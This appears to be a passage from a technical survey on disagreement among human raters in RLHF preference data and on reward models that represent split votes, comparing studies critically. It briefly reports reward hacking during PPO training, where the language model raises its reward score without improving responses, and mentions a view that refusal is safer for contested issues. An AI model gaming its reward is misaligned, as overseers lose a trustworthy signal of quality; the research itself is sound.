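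### Firm and wavering raters

A more direct test is to ask the same rater again. Let $p_i$ be the probability that rater $i$ chooses the first response on any one occasion. A rater with a firm preference has a $p_i$ of 1 or 0, and a rater who wavers has one in between. The population share $p^*$ is the average of $p_i$ over all raters. Three very different populations can have a share of 0.75:

| | Firm | Wavering | Mixed |
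|---|---|---|---|
| Who the raters are | Three quarters always choose the first response, one quarter always the second | Everyone chooses the first response 75% of the time | Half always choose the first response, half toss a coin |
| Two different raters, asked once each, disagree | 37.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| One rater, asked twice, switches | 0% | 37.5% | 25% |

Collecting one vote per rater doesn't distinguish these populations, whether there are two raters or a hundred. In all three, a randomly drawn rater chooses the first response with probability 0.75, so the number of votes for it follows the same binomial distribution. Collecting a second vote from the same person does distinguish them.

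The general rule is short. Two different raters disagree with probability $D = 2p^*(1-p^*)$. One rater switches with probability $p_i(1-p_i) + (1-p_i)p_i$, so the average switching rate is

$$W = 2\,\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)] = 2p^* - 2\,\mathbb{E}[p_i^2]$$

Since the average of $p_i^2$ equals $p^{*2}$ plus the variance of $p_i$, this gives

$$D - W = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$$

The gap between the two rates measures how much disagreement comes from stable differences between people, and $1 - W/D$ expresses this as a fraction of all disagreement. The fraction is 1 for the firm population, 0 for the wavering one and 1/3 for the mixed one.

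Averages over many comparisons work the same way. Suppose two raters judge each of 200 comparisons, and one of the two judges each comparison again two weeks later. The raters disagree with each other on 70 comparisons, or 35%, and the repeated vote differs from the original on 28, or 14%. The stable fraction is then

$$1 - \frac{0.14}{0.35} = 0.6$$

so 60% of the disagreement comes from differences between people and 40% from wavering. The repeated votes shouldn't enter the soft labels, because a person who votes twice is still one rater. The calculation also needs both kinds of repetition, since a dataset with one rater per comparison has no $D$, however often that rater returns.

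The distinction matters to users even though both populations produce the same soft label. If a chatbot always gives the first response, a quarter of users in the firm population get the response they like less every time, and offering them the other one would help. In the wavering population, no user consistently prefers the second response, so personalisation would not help.

Consistent votes can still be mistakes. Chew and colleagues give the example of a rater who twice labels a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures as false because she lacks the medical knowledge. A rater who never checks arithmetic will keep choosing a fluent response with a wrong total. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) add in their position paper, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, that raters may interpret the question differently. One takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive,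 and both answer consistently. Repeating the question can't reveal this, but asking raters for their reasons might. For factual errors, a developer could point out the error and see whether the rater still makes the same choice.

Nor is wavering always carelessness. A rater who finds two responses equally good has to choose somehow, and may well choose differently next time.

### Do raters give the same answer twice?

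*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested whether people repeat their own choices between responses. Participants compared pairs of answers to queries from their own ChatGPT history. The model had stored facts about the participant when it wrote one answer but not the other. Ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). Preferences that were strong the first time held in 74% of cases, and slight ones in 59%.

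That is a lot of changed answers, especially since the researchers had selected pairs with substantial differences. Some of the changes were probably not full reversals, because participants could also answer "about the same" the second time. Treating the 75 comparisons as independent gives a 95% interval of about 57% to 77%, but they come from only ten people, so the true uncertainty is greater.

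The result doesn't give a stable fraction, because each participant judged her own queries and nobody else voted on them. Using a disagreement rate from another project doesn't work either. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers disagreed with each other on 28% of summary comparisons, and combining that with a switching rate of 32% would give a negative stable fraction, which is impossible when both rates come from the same kind of raters and comparisons.

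Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many ratings don't express a preference at all. They draw on public opinion research in which people who were asked the same political question months apart gave almost unrelated answers on several issues. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Other answers are constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind.

Researchers searched the PRISM data on AI responses for cases in which one person gave scores at least 15 points apart, on a 100-point scale, to responses to nearly identical prompts. They found 136 pairs of ratings. The responses were also identical in only 65 of these pairs, so in the other 71 the person may have liked one response better. In 44 of the 65, the same model had written both responses. In one of these cases, a person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on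 different occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as misreadings or confusion about the task, and 1 as a real but unsettled preference.

These cases show that large reversals happen, but not how often, because the search excluded repeats with similar scores. The classification is also partly circular. The researchers assumed that nobody could plausibly have a preference about greetings, and then found that every inconsistency in rating them was a non-attitude.

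Most of the numerical results come from *PluriHarms* (2026), a benchmark in which US raters scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater and theme, they calculated an inconsistency ratio by dividing the variance of the rater's scores by the variance expected from a random selection of the prompts that person had rated. Raters with higher ratios gave lower harm scores on average, with a correlation of −0.65. The half of raters with the lower ratios scored prompts about 13 points higher than the other half. They conclude that inconsistency doesn't average out, because it makes the average harm score lower.

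But the ratio compares scores for different prompts on the same theme, so it doesn't measure whether a rater gives the same answer twice. Suppose five prompts about self-injury range from a safety question to a request for instructions. A rater who scores all of them at 90 has a variance of zero. Another who scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, in order of severity, has a high variance and a lower average, though she may have been more careful. A negative correlation could therefore arise because strict raters judge by topic and lenient ones by the details of the request. That difference in standards would support the view that split votes show different preferences.

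Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing raters with high ratios reverses the majority judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts. But in their appendix, which simulates panels of five raters, the majority changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of raters, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. These add up to 28, which is 18.6% of about 150 prompts, so the reported figure may combine the results of two opposite filters. Drawing from a random half of the raters would also change some majorities, because the result can easily change for prompts with an average near the threshold. Only changes beyond that baseline are an effect of filtering. The researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

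Another of their tests is more informative for soft labels. It used three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words, according to one researcher's judgement. In 16.7% of cases, a rater's two scores were more than 30 points apart. The pairs behaved differently:

| Request | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 points | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording |
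|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about Goldman Sachs executives | 5.0% | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| How to reverse-engineer an app | 22.2% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| How to override a reactor's safety controls | 24.2% | 79.6 | 64.7 |

For the app, many individuals changed their scores a lot, but the changes cancelled out and the average hardly moved. For the reactor, the wording moved the whole group by 15 points. When raters waver independently, the soft label is noisy, and adding raters reduces the noise. A shared reaction to wording, or to a response's position on the screen, shifts the label itself, and adding raters who see the same version won't correct it.

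### Evidence for stable differences

Other studies found raters who were consistent with themselves but not with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again after a long delay and in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. Different raters agreed much less, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61 for similarity of form and 0.33 for similarity of meaning. However, two different raters would also often be within one point of each other on a five-point scale, so these figures overstate the contrast.

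Chew and colleagues apply their framework to VariErr, a dataset in which four raters decided whether one sentence follows from another and explained each answer. Two months later, the same raters judged everyone's answers and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them. In the fitted model, a typical rater rejected about 7% of her own answers. When the researchers counted every departure from the consensus as an error, error rates varied mostly between items, as expected if split votes are mistakes on items that are hard for everyone. When they instead counted an answer as an error only if the rater who gave it later rejected it, error rates barely differed between items, but some raters rejected far more of their own answers than others.

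Agreement between these raters was still modest. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) reports kappas between 0.31 and 0.41 for the six pairs of raters. The raters also favoured different labels, with one choosing "neutral" most often and another "contradiction". Low agreement between people who mostly stand by their own answers suggests stable differences. However, approving a reason that one once wrote is easier than reaching the same conclusion afresh, so this isn't a pure test of whether raters repeat their answers, and the task has little to do with taste.

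Demographic data can't replace asking raters the same question again. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, modelled ratings of harmful language while allowing each rater and each text its own baseline. In two datasets they analysed in full, no rater characteristic had a clear effect of its own. Some mattered only in combination with features of the text. In one dataset, hateful words influenced older raters' scores more than younger raters' scores. Ghafouri and colleagues likewise found that age, education, politics and similar traits explained almost none of the variation in their inconsistency ratio. A developer who finds no difference between groups therefore can't conclude that split votes are noise, because people within a group may have firm and opposite preferences.

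Asking raters to judge some items twice adds little to the cost of having two raters per comparison. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, in a different session if possible or after at least 20 other items. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 budget. The five raters in that example each judge a separate fifth of 10,000 items, so the design would measure each rater's consistency but not disagreement between raters. They also suggest 15–20 repeats per rater to identify unreliable individuals. With 20 repeats, the margin of error for a rater who is consistent 70% of the time is about ±20 percentage points, so the pooled rate for all raters is more useful than a ranking of individuals.

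### How the question affects the split

A rater's answer may also depend on how the project asks for it. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 people on a graduate computer science course judge 720 items from a dataset published by Anthropic. Two people judged each item, which consisted of a conversation and two possible responses. They scored each response from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose between the two or stated no preference.

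Neither format produced clearly better agreement. Two raters gave the same answer on 59% of items when they chose directly (weighted kappa 0.40) and on 54% when the researchers derived the choice from their scores (0.38). This is evidence against the common view that comparisons are more reliable than scores, at least when raters have deliberately vague instructions about what counts as quality.

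Raters often disagreed with themselves when the format changed. A person's direct choice matched the choice implied by their own scores on only 60% of items, about the same rate as for two different people using the same format. Most of the mismatches involved a tie in one format and a preference in the other. Outright reversals occurred on 12% of items, only somewhat less often than between two people who gave scores (14%) or two people who chose directly (19%).

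The items on which the two raters strongly disagreed mostly differed between the two formats. The two sets of items had an overlap of 0.25, and the amounts of disagreement had a correlation of 0.2. Dsouza and Kovatchev infer that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the item. Their data can't separate this effect from wavering, where raters change their answers between rounds, because nobody repeated a task in the same format. Suppose everyone agrees on half the comparisons, and every rater tosses a coin each time on the other half. The contested comparisons are then the same in both rounds, but the correlation between the two rounds of disagreement is only one third. Wavering can therefore produce a low correlation even if the format has no effect.

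This suggests that the raters lacked firm preferences or that at least one format recorded them inaccurately, because otherwise the same two people would have disagreed on the same items both times. The result also shows why pooling formats is a poor way to get more votes. When the researchers combined all four judgements of each item, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.45, almost the same as the 0.44 for direct comparisons alone, and the four judgements still came from two people.

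Raters who are forced to choose between two responses can split even when they find both acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia to mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not, and to explain why. Three people judged each of the 107 prompts, most of which were on topics where cultural, religious or regional background could affect the answer. For example, the date of independence could be given as 1957, which is right for the Federation of Malaya, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. For 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two of the three responses were each acceptable to a majority of the raters.

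Chua and colleagues take this as evidence that choosing a single winner discards answers that people consider valid. The 79% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because participants accepted 65% of all responses (625 of 963). If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-accepted responses. The figure therefore shows that participants accepted responses readily, but not that they agreed on which ones were valid. The written explanations support Chua and colleagues' conclusion better, because they give practical or cultural reasons for accepting responses that didn't win.

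Picking one winner also made the preferences look stronger than they were. Participants accepted the response in position B 220 times and the one in position A 212 times. But A was the single winner on 57 prompts and B on 36, probably because ties went to the response listed first.

When raters find both responses acceptable, a split vote is neither a mistake nor a sign of conflict, but a soft label can't distinguish it from a real dispute. Suppose four raters split 2–2. If all four would accept either response, the developer can safely use either one. If each finds the response they voted against unacceptable, any choice will disappoint half the users. The soft label is 0.5 in both cases. A project could tell them apart by asking raters, after they choose, whether the other response would also have been acceptable.

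## How is one reward model trained on split votes, and what does it gain?

A reward model's output determines how it can represent a split vote. A Bradley–Terry model gives each response a single score, so disagreement can only bring two scores closer together. A mean-variance model predicts an average score and a spread, which can be wide for a response that divides raters. A categorical model predicts the share of raters who would give each rating, for example on a scale from 1 to 5.

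### Bradley–Terry on soft labels

Fang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models on soft labels with the cross-entropy loss from the first section, which moves each predicted share towards the observed one. They compared them with models trained on majority labels.

Zhang and colleagues instead entered every vote as a separate training example, which gives the same loss as soft labels if each comparison is weighted by its number of votes. Every comparison in MultiPref has four raters, so the weights make no difference unless some raters call a tie. In HelpSteer2, a comparison with five raters gets 5/3 the weight of one with three. This is reasonable because five votes estimate the population share more accurately. A developer who wants every prompt to count equally can use soft labels without these weights.

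### Graded labels and margins

Raters can often say that a response is only slightly better. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) turn such answers into numbers, for example 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.5 for a tie, and use the same loss as for soft labels. They assume only that the numbers average out to the share of the population that prefers the response. If this holds, finer labels reduce the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a model can fit random noise, so the model is less prone to overfitting than one trained on single either-or votes.

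The assumption can easily fail. Suppose 75% of people slightly prefer the first response, which is labelled 0.75, and 25% strongly prefer the second, which is labelled 0. The labels then average about 0.56, although 75% of people prefer the first response. Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the response. Raters would then be predicting other people's preferences instead of stating their own.

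The experiments simulated the labels from the scores of a large reward model. With five levels instead of either-or labels, accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark rose from 76.7% to 81.0% for a small Llama model and from 82.4% to 85.8% for a small Gemma model. The simulated labels satisfied the assumption by design, so the results show that less noisy labels help, but not that people use "slightly better" in this way.

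Including ties in training also helped: when they made up a quarter of the comparisons, cross-entropy against the simulated shares fell from 1.04 to 0.33 for the Llama model and from 6.48 to 0.60 for Gemma. A model that always predicts 0.5 would score 0.69, so without ties both models were badly overconfident. This is a reason not to discard evenly split comparisons, as Fang and colleagues do.

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, keep the hard label but require the preferred response to lead by a margin that depends on the vote:

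$$L=-\ln\sigma(\Delta-m),\qquad m=|2s-1|$$

The margin is 0 for a 5–5 vote, 0.6 for 8–2 and 1 for a unanimous vote. As with any hard label, no finite score gap minimizes this loss, so training keeps pushing the scores apart even when the vote is evenly split. The margin strengthens that push on unanimous comparisons but, unlike a soft label, doesn't limit the gap on contested ones.

Padmakumar and colleagues got their votes by querying one language model ten times per comparison. They tested the resulting reward model on 150 comparisons for which three people had estimated how many out of ten people would prefer each response. On the 106 prompts with several acceptable answers, the correlation between predictions and estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63. On the other 44, it stayed at 0.80. With so few comparisons, the improvement could be due to chance.

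### Contested or equally good?

A soft label of 0.5 can come from raters who are firmly divided or from raters who would accept either response. A Bradley–Terry model can't distinguish the two cases, because the best-fitting score difference is zero in both.

A more complicated model can't identify why votes split if it sees only forced choices. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that the same vote shares can come from raters who waver, raters who firmly disagree, or raters who have no preference but must pick something. If a share $p^*$ of the population's votes goes to one response, the fraction of raters without a preference can be anything from zero to $1-|2p^*-1|$. For example, if half the raters preferred the first response and the other half tossed a coin, the first response would get 75% of the votes.

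Letting raters report no preference reveals that fraction, and asking the same raters again separates firm disagreement from wavering. Saravanan and colleagues confirmed this only on simulated data, with 512 forced choices per comparison, far more than any real preference dataset has. Still, the proof implies that if the other two designs recognise contested comparisons better than a Bradley–Terry model, they must be using additional information from raters or assumptions about how comparisons are related.

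### An average and a spread for each response

A mean-variance model treats the scores that different people would give a response as a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma_r$. If the scores for the two responses are independent, the predicted share is

$$q=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_{r,1}^2+\sigma_{r,2}^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. The idea goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927. With means of 2 and 0 and spreads of 1, the predicted share is 0.92. If both spreads are 2, it falls to 0.76, although the means haven't changed.

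Zhang and colleagues also use ties and the strength of preferences. In their version, a rater calls a tie if her two scores differ by less than 0.5, has a slight preference if they differ by 0.5 to 1.5, and has a significant preference if they differ by more. The model then makes different predictions for two pairs that both have a predicted share of 0.5:

| | Equally good responses | Divisive responses |
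|---|---|---|
| Mean scores | Equal | Equal |
| Spread of each response | 0.25 | 2 |
| Ties | 84% | 14% |
| Slight preferences, either way | 16% | 26% |
| Significant preferences, either way | Almost 0% | 60% |

During training, the developer adjusts the means and spreads until the predicted percentages match the raters' answers as closely as possible. Zhang and colleagues also account for a rater giving similar scores to two responses they find similar. They set the correlation between the two scores to the share of ties times a constant, which they choose using separate data.

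To find contested comparisons, they calculate $|\mu_1-\mu_2|-\lambda(\sigma_{r,1}+\sigma_{r,2})$, where $\lambda$ is another constant chosen in the same way. The value is low when the responses have similar means, wide spreads or both.

### A distribution over ratings

A bell curve has one peak, so it fits a response that most raters find mediocre better than one that half love and half hate. A categorical model can represent both. For HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict the share of raters who would give a response each score from 1 to 5. They measured how divisive a response is by multiplying the predicted shares of 1s and 5s. The product is 0.16 if the model predicts that 40% of raters will give a 1 and 40% a 5, and zero if it predicts that everyone will give a 3.

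Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* how to train such a model without any ratings. Their model predicts a distribution over ratings for each response, and the probability that the first response wins is

$$q=\sum_{a>b}P_1(a)\,P_2(b)$$

the total probability of all combinations in which it has the higher rating. The Bradley–Terry model is a special case of the continuous version of this approach, with every distribution having the same fixed shape.

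Chen and colleagues argue that a distribution with several peaks can capture disagreement between raters. But they train on one winner per comparison, which by their analysis steadily pushes the winner towards the highest rating and the loser towards the lowest. In their main results, they measure how often the model picks the right response, not whether its distributions match the raters'.

Separate distributions also lose the link between the two scores each rater gave. In the first section's scoring example, the four raters gave the first response 5, 4, 6 and 1 and the second 4, 3, 5 and 7, so three of the four preferred the first. But if a developer draws one score from each list independently, the first response wins 6 of the 16 combinations, ties 2 and loses 8. Even a model that predicted both lists exactly would put the share preferring the first response at 0.44, counting ties as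 half, instead of 0.75. The correlation in Zhang and colleagues' mean-variance model is meant to address this, but they use it only in training.

### Why choices can't determine the spread

Means of 20 and 0 with spreads of 10 give the same predicted share as means of 2 and 0 with spreads of 1. Fang and colleagues prove more generally that predictions don't change if we multiply all means and spreads by the same positive number or add the same constant to every mean. We therefore can't tell whether a spread is 1 or 10 from votes that only record which response won.

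Multiplying every spread by ten doesn't change which response has the widest, but the multiplier can differ from prompt to prompt because raters compare only responses to the same prompt. A model could multiply every mean and spread by ten on medical questions and leave recipes alone without changing any of its predictions. The spreads would then make medical questions look much more contested than recipes, although the votes gave no reason to think so.

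In practice, a neural network tends to give similar outputs for similar text, which limits the possible solutions, but the one it learns may still be uninformative. When Fang and colleagues trained a mean-variance model on HelpSteer2 choices, its means and spreads were strongly correlated, so the spreads added little information.

The fixed cut-offs in Zhang and colleagues' model solve the scaling problem, because a score difference below 0.5 always counts as a tie. If all means and spreads were ten times larger, the model would predict far fewer ties than the raters reported. But one comparison still reveals only the spread of the difference, not how much each response contributes to it.

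Fang and colleagues solve the problem with two quality thresholds, which they call anchors. For each response, they ask whether its quality is above a low threshold $\tau_1$ and whether it is above a high one $\tau_2$. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the probabilities of a yes, and let $z_1=\Phi^{-1}(q_1)$ and $z_2=\Phi^{-1}(q_2)$ be the corresponding points on the normal curve. Then

$$\sigma_r=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad \mu=\tau_1+\sigma_r z_1$$

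Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. For response A, 84% of people say it is above the low threshold and 50% say it is above the high one. This gives $z_1=1$ and $z_2=0$, so the spread is 2 and the mean is 1. For response B, the figures are 98% and 50%, so $z_1$ is about 2 and the spread is 1, with the same mean. The high threshold alone would not distinguish A from B, because both get 50% there.

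The formula requires the share of people who say yes, but Fang and colleagues have no human answers to these questions. Instead, they take one score per response from an external reward model or a DeepSeek judge and set the low and high thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores. If a judge always gives a response the same score, there is no spread in its scores for that response, so the predicted spread may partly reflect how hard it is to guess the judge's score rather than how much people disagree.

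In a simulation, the method recovered both means and spreads, but the quality labels came from the same distributions as the votes. To meet this condition with people, a developer would need quality judgements from the same population that casts the votes. To check the spread for an individual response, the developer would also need at least two people to judge it.

### Finding contested comparisons

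Zhang and colleagues tested how well reward models recognise comparisons in which raters significantly preferred opposite responses. They trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on 500 comparisons from each dataset. For Bradley–Terry and regression models, they treated a small difference between the two responses' scores as a sign of disagreement. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen contested comparison gets a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen uncontested one. Guessing would give 0.5.

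| Model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, every vote | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean-variance, winners only | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean-variance, with ties and strength | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Categorical | n/a | n/a | 65.9% | 0.648 |

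Two large published reward models, Skywork and Nemotron, scored 0.494 and 0.400 on MultiPref. No single-score model did better than chance on either dataset, and using every vote instead of the majority vote made almost no difference.

Nemotron's AUROC of 0.400 is worse than chance, probably because small score differences mostly identify ties. A regression model trained on aggregated HelpSteer2 scores gave an average difference of 0.86 when most raters called a tie, 1.34 when they strongly disagreed, and 1.57 when they agreed on a winner. Contested responses are often very different, so a model that gives each response a single score tends to score them far apart. Reversing the rule, so that a large difference signals disagreement, would raise Nemotron's AUROC to 0.600, nearly as high as the best mean-variance model's. The reversed rule isn't reliable, though, since on HelpSteer2 it would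 give the Bradley–Terry models only 0.51 to 0.52.

Soft labels reduce score differences whether or not raters agree. On MultiPref comparisons where no rater opposed the winner, the average predicted share for the preferred response was 0.79 when the model was trained on majority labels and 0.67 when it was trained on every vote. On comparisons that raters agreed were ties, the share fell from 0.66 to 0.58. The model apparently couldn't predict from the text which comparisons raters would agree on, so it became less confident about all of them.

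Classifiers seem to benefit more. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, training on all labels raised the correlation between the model's uncertainty and people's disagreement from 0.13 to 0.28 on sentence pairs and from 0.35 to 0.49 on images. Each sentence pair had 100 labels and each image had 50, compared with three to five votes per item in Zhang and colleagues' data, so the labels were a much more precise measure of where people disagree.

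The mean-variance model with ties and strength did better, which is consistent with the proof that choices alone are not enough. But Zhang and colleagues changed the loss and added the correlation at the same time, so the table doesn't show which change helped. The test was also small. If strong disagreement was as common in the test data as in the full datasets, there were about 55 such comparisons from MultiPref and 75 from HelpSteer2, and the 95% margins of error are roughly ±0.08 and ±0.07.

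Even 0.648 is too low for the model to replace a second rater. Suppose 15% of comparisons are contested and a developer flags the 15% with the highest disagreement scores. If the scores of contested and uncontested comparisons follow bell curves of equal width, only about 27% of the flagged comparisons would be contested. The flags could help the developer decide where to collect more votes, but they would be a poor basis for deleting data.

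Zhang and colleagues used the categorical model to search WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, for divisive prompts. Of the 50 prompts it ranked highest, 21 led some models to comply and others to refuse, and 8 were underspecified. Zhang and colleagues didn't report how common such prompts are in the rest of the benchmark, so it isn't clear how much the ranking improved on a random search.

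### Soft labels against majority labels

Fang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models of three sizes on both kinds of label. RewardBench names one correct response per comparison, while PPE-P tests predictions of human preferences. The table shows accuracy on the former and the Brier score, where lower is better, on the latter:

| Training data and model size | RewardBench, soft | RewardBench, majority | PPE-P Brier, soft | PPE-P Brier, majority |
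|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 1B | 44.7% | 58.6% | 0.248 | 0.288 |
| MultiPref, 3B | 71.7% | 75.9% | 0.236 | 0.295 |
| MultiPref, 8B | 72.6% | 69.0% | 0.234 | 0.275 |
| HelpSteer2, 1B | 72.2% | 73.5% | 0.241 | 0.241 |
| HelpSteer2, 8B | 87.1% | 85.1% | 0.248 | 0.235 |
| HelpSteer3, 1B | 69.1% | 64.8% | 0.276 | 0.291 |
| HelpSteer3, 3B | 79.4% | 77.7% | 0.267 | 0.285 |
| PersonalLLM, 1B | 71.3% | 68.6% | 0.262 | 0.310 |

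Neither type of label was consistently more accurate. Soft labels gave higher accuracy in five of these eight cases, and on MultiPref the better label depended on the size of the model. The smallest MultiPref model trained on soft labels scored below chance, which suggests that the training failed and is weak evidence about the labels. Fang and colleagues don't report variation between repeated runs. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the standard deviation between runs on the same benchmark reached 1.8 percentage points, even excluding the models trained only on ties, so differences of two or three points may not mean much.

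The advantage of soft labels is clearer in calibration on PPE-P, where they gave a lower Brier score in six of eight cases, a tie in one and a higher score in one. Soft labels made both HelpSteer3 models and the PersonalLLM model less overconfident, but these models' probabilities were still not useful, because their Brier scores were worse than the 0.25 that always predicting 0.5 would give.

Adding the two quality thresholds raised RewardBench accuracy much more. The 3B model trained on MultiPref reached 78% to 82%, depending on the source of the quality labels. But those sources themselves scored 82% to 93% on the benchmark, so the reward model may just have learned from a better judge. Fang and colleagues did not compare it with a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same quality labels, which would have tested this. On PPE-P, the version that used the smaller DeepSeek judge was slightly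 less accurate (58.2%) than the model trained on soft labels alone (59.3%).

### Can a benchmark with one right answer show the benefit?

Singh and colleagues argue that judging a model only by its accuracy against hard labels penalises honest uncertainty. Strictly speaking, accuracy ignores uncertainty, because a prediction of 0.6 counts the same as one of 0.99 if both favour the right response. The penalty appears when researchers calculate a calibration measure, such as the Brier score, against a single winner. Suppose 60% of people prefer the first response:

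| Predicted share | Correct winner? | Squared error against the winner | Squared error against the 60% share | Average squared error against single votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Yes | 0.16 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.99 | Yes | 0.0001 | 0.15 | 0.39 |

The overconfident prediction scores almost perfectly when measured against the majority winner, while the correct one scores poorly. The correct prediction scores better when both are measured against individual people's votes, even if each comparison has only one vote. PPE-P can therefore reward a model for predicting vote shares well, provided its labels are unfiltered individual votes rather than majorities.

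RewardBench can still test whether soft labels make a reward model worse at choosing between a response with a factual error and one without. The model should favour the correct response in such cases, however raters voted on other prompts. But neither the loss on MultiPref nor the gain on HelpSteer3 shows whether soft labels improve the model's predictions of how people split.

### Effects on reinforcement learning

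The practical case for soft labels looks stronger in reinforcement learning. Fang and colleagues used their MultiPref reward models to train a small Llama model with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, and used a separate 13B reward model to judge its responses to 500 prompts. Response quality soon declined when the reward model was trained on majority labels or was a mean-variance model without quality thresholds. Fang and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, in which the language model learns to raise its score without giving better responses. They don't report such a decline for the Bradley–Terry model trained on soft labels. In best-of-n sampling, the three reward models performed about equally well.

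The size of the scores may explain why only PPO showed a difference. Best-of-n sampling picks the response with the highest score, so doubling every score doesn't change which one is picked. PPO balances the score against a penalty for moving away from the original model. Majority labels produce larger score differences, so the same penalty restrains the language model less. Unless the scores are rescaled, soft labels could look better only because they act like a stronger penalty. Tuning the penalty separately for each reward model would show whether any advantage remains.

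The versions with quality thresholds did best in both settings. With these models, a developer can also select responses by a low quantile of the predicted scores instead of the mean. Responses A and B in the threshold example both have a mean of 1, but their 25th percentiles are −0.35 and 0.33, so this rule would choose B. In Fang and colleagues' test, lower quantiles led to better responses, according to the 13B judge. If the spreads reflected human disagreement, the rule would favour responses that few people dislike. The test can't confirm this, because the judge also gives only one score per response, which doesn't measure how many people would be dissatisfied.

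## Can a set of reward models reproduce the split?

A single reward model can express a 3–1 vote as a predicted share of 0.75, but a developer who uses its scores to choose between the two responses will still pick the majority's choice every time. Halpern and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) instead train several reward models. Each model votes for the response it scores higher, and the weighted votes should split as people's votes do. Fang and colleagues class this method with the mean-variance and categorical models of the previous section because all three represent a distribution of opinions.

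### Pairwise calibration

Suppose there are $k$ reward models with weights $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_k$ that add up to 1. The predicted share is the total weight of the models that prefer the first response:

$$q=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(\text{first})>r_j(\text{second})\big]$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[\dots]$ is 1 if model $j$ scores the first response higher and 0 otherwise. In the business-plan example, add a third response that is brief and neutral, and suppose three reward models rank all three:

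| Reward model | Weight | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | blunt, gentle, brief |
| 2 | 0.25 | brief, blunt, gentle |
| 3 | 0.25 | gentle, brief, blunt |

Models 1 and 2 score the blunt response above the gentle one, so the predicted share preferring blunt is 0.75, as in the 3–1 vote. The predicted share is also 0.75 for gentle over brief, and 0.5 for blunt over brief.

No Bradley–Terry model can produce all three of these shares. Each share of 0.75 requires a score lead of $\ln 3$, so the blunt response would lead the brief one by $2\ln 3$, which predicts a share of 0.9 instead of 0.5. A single model trained equally on all three comparisons would settle at 0.58, 0.58 and 0.67. A later survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), explains that with unlimited data and a free choice of score for every response, Bradley–Terry training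 still ranks responses by their Borda score, the average share of people who prefer a response to a randomly drawn alternative. Here the blunt response ranks first, and its higher score hides the fact that half the raters prefer the brief one.

A set of reward models is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(q-p^*)^2\big]\le\varepsilon$$

where the average runs over prompts and over pairs of responses from the original language model. With $\varepsilon=0.0025$, the typical error is five percentage points. But a set that is exactly right on 99% of comparisons and wrong by 50 points on the rest has the same average.

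This requirement is stricter than the usual calibration. The earlier model that predicted 0.7 for true shares of 1 and 0.4 would pass the usual test but have a pairwise calibration error of 0.09.

To use the set, a developer trains a separate language model on each reward model. Halpern and colleagues suggest showing users the models' different answers, merging the answers into one, choosing the model that fits a user's stated preference, or drawing a model at random for each request, according to the weights. Random draws keep the answers varied but don't satisfy more users than always giving the more popular response. If 75% of users prefer the first response and the system gives it 75% of the time, a user gets the response she prefers with probability $0.75^2+0.25^2$, or 62.5%. Always giving the first response would satisfy 75%. For highly contested or sensitive issues, they often consider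 a neutral answer or a refusal safer than reproducing the split.

### Why each model casts a whole vote

A model that scores the first response slightly higher than the second counts as much in $q$ as one that scores it much higher. This is correct for best-of-n sampling with two candidates, because the system picks the higher-scoring response whatever the margin.

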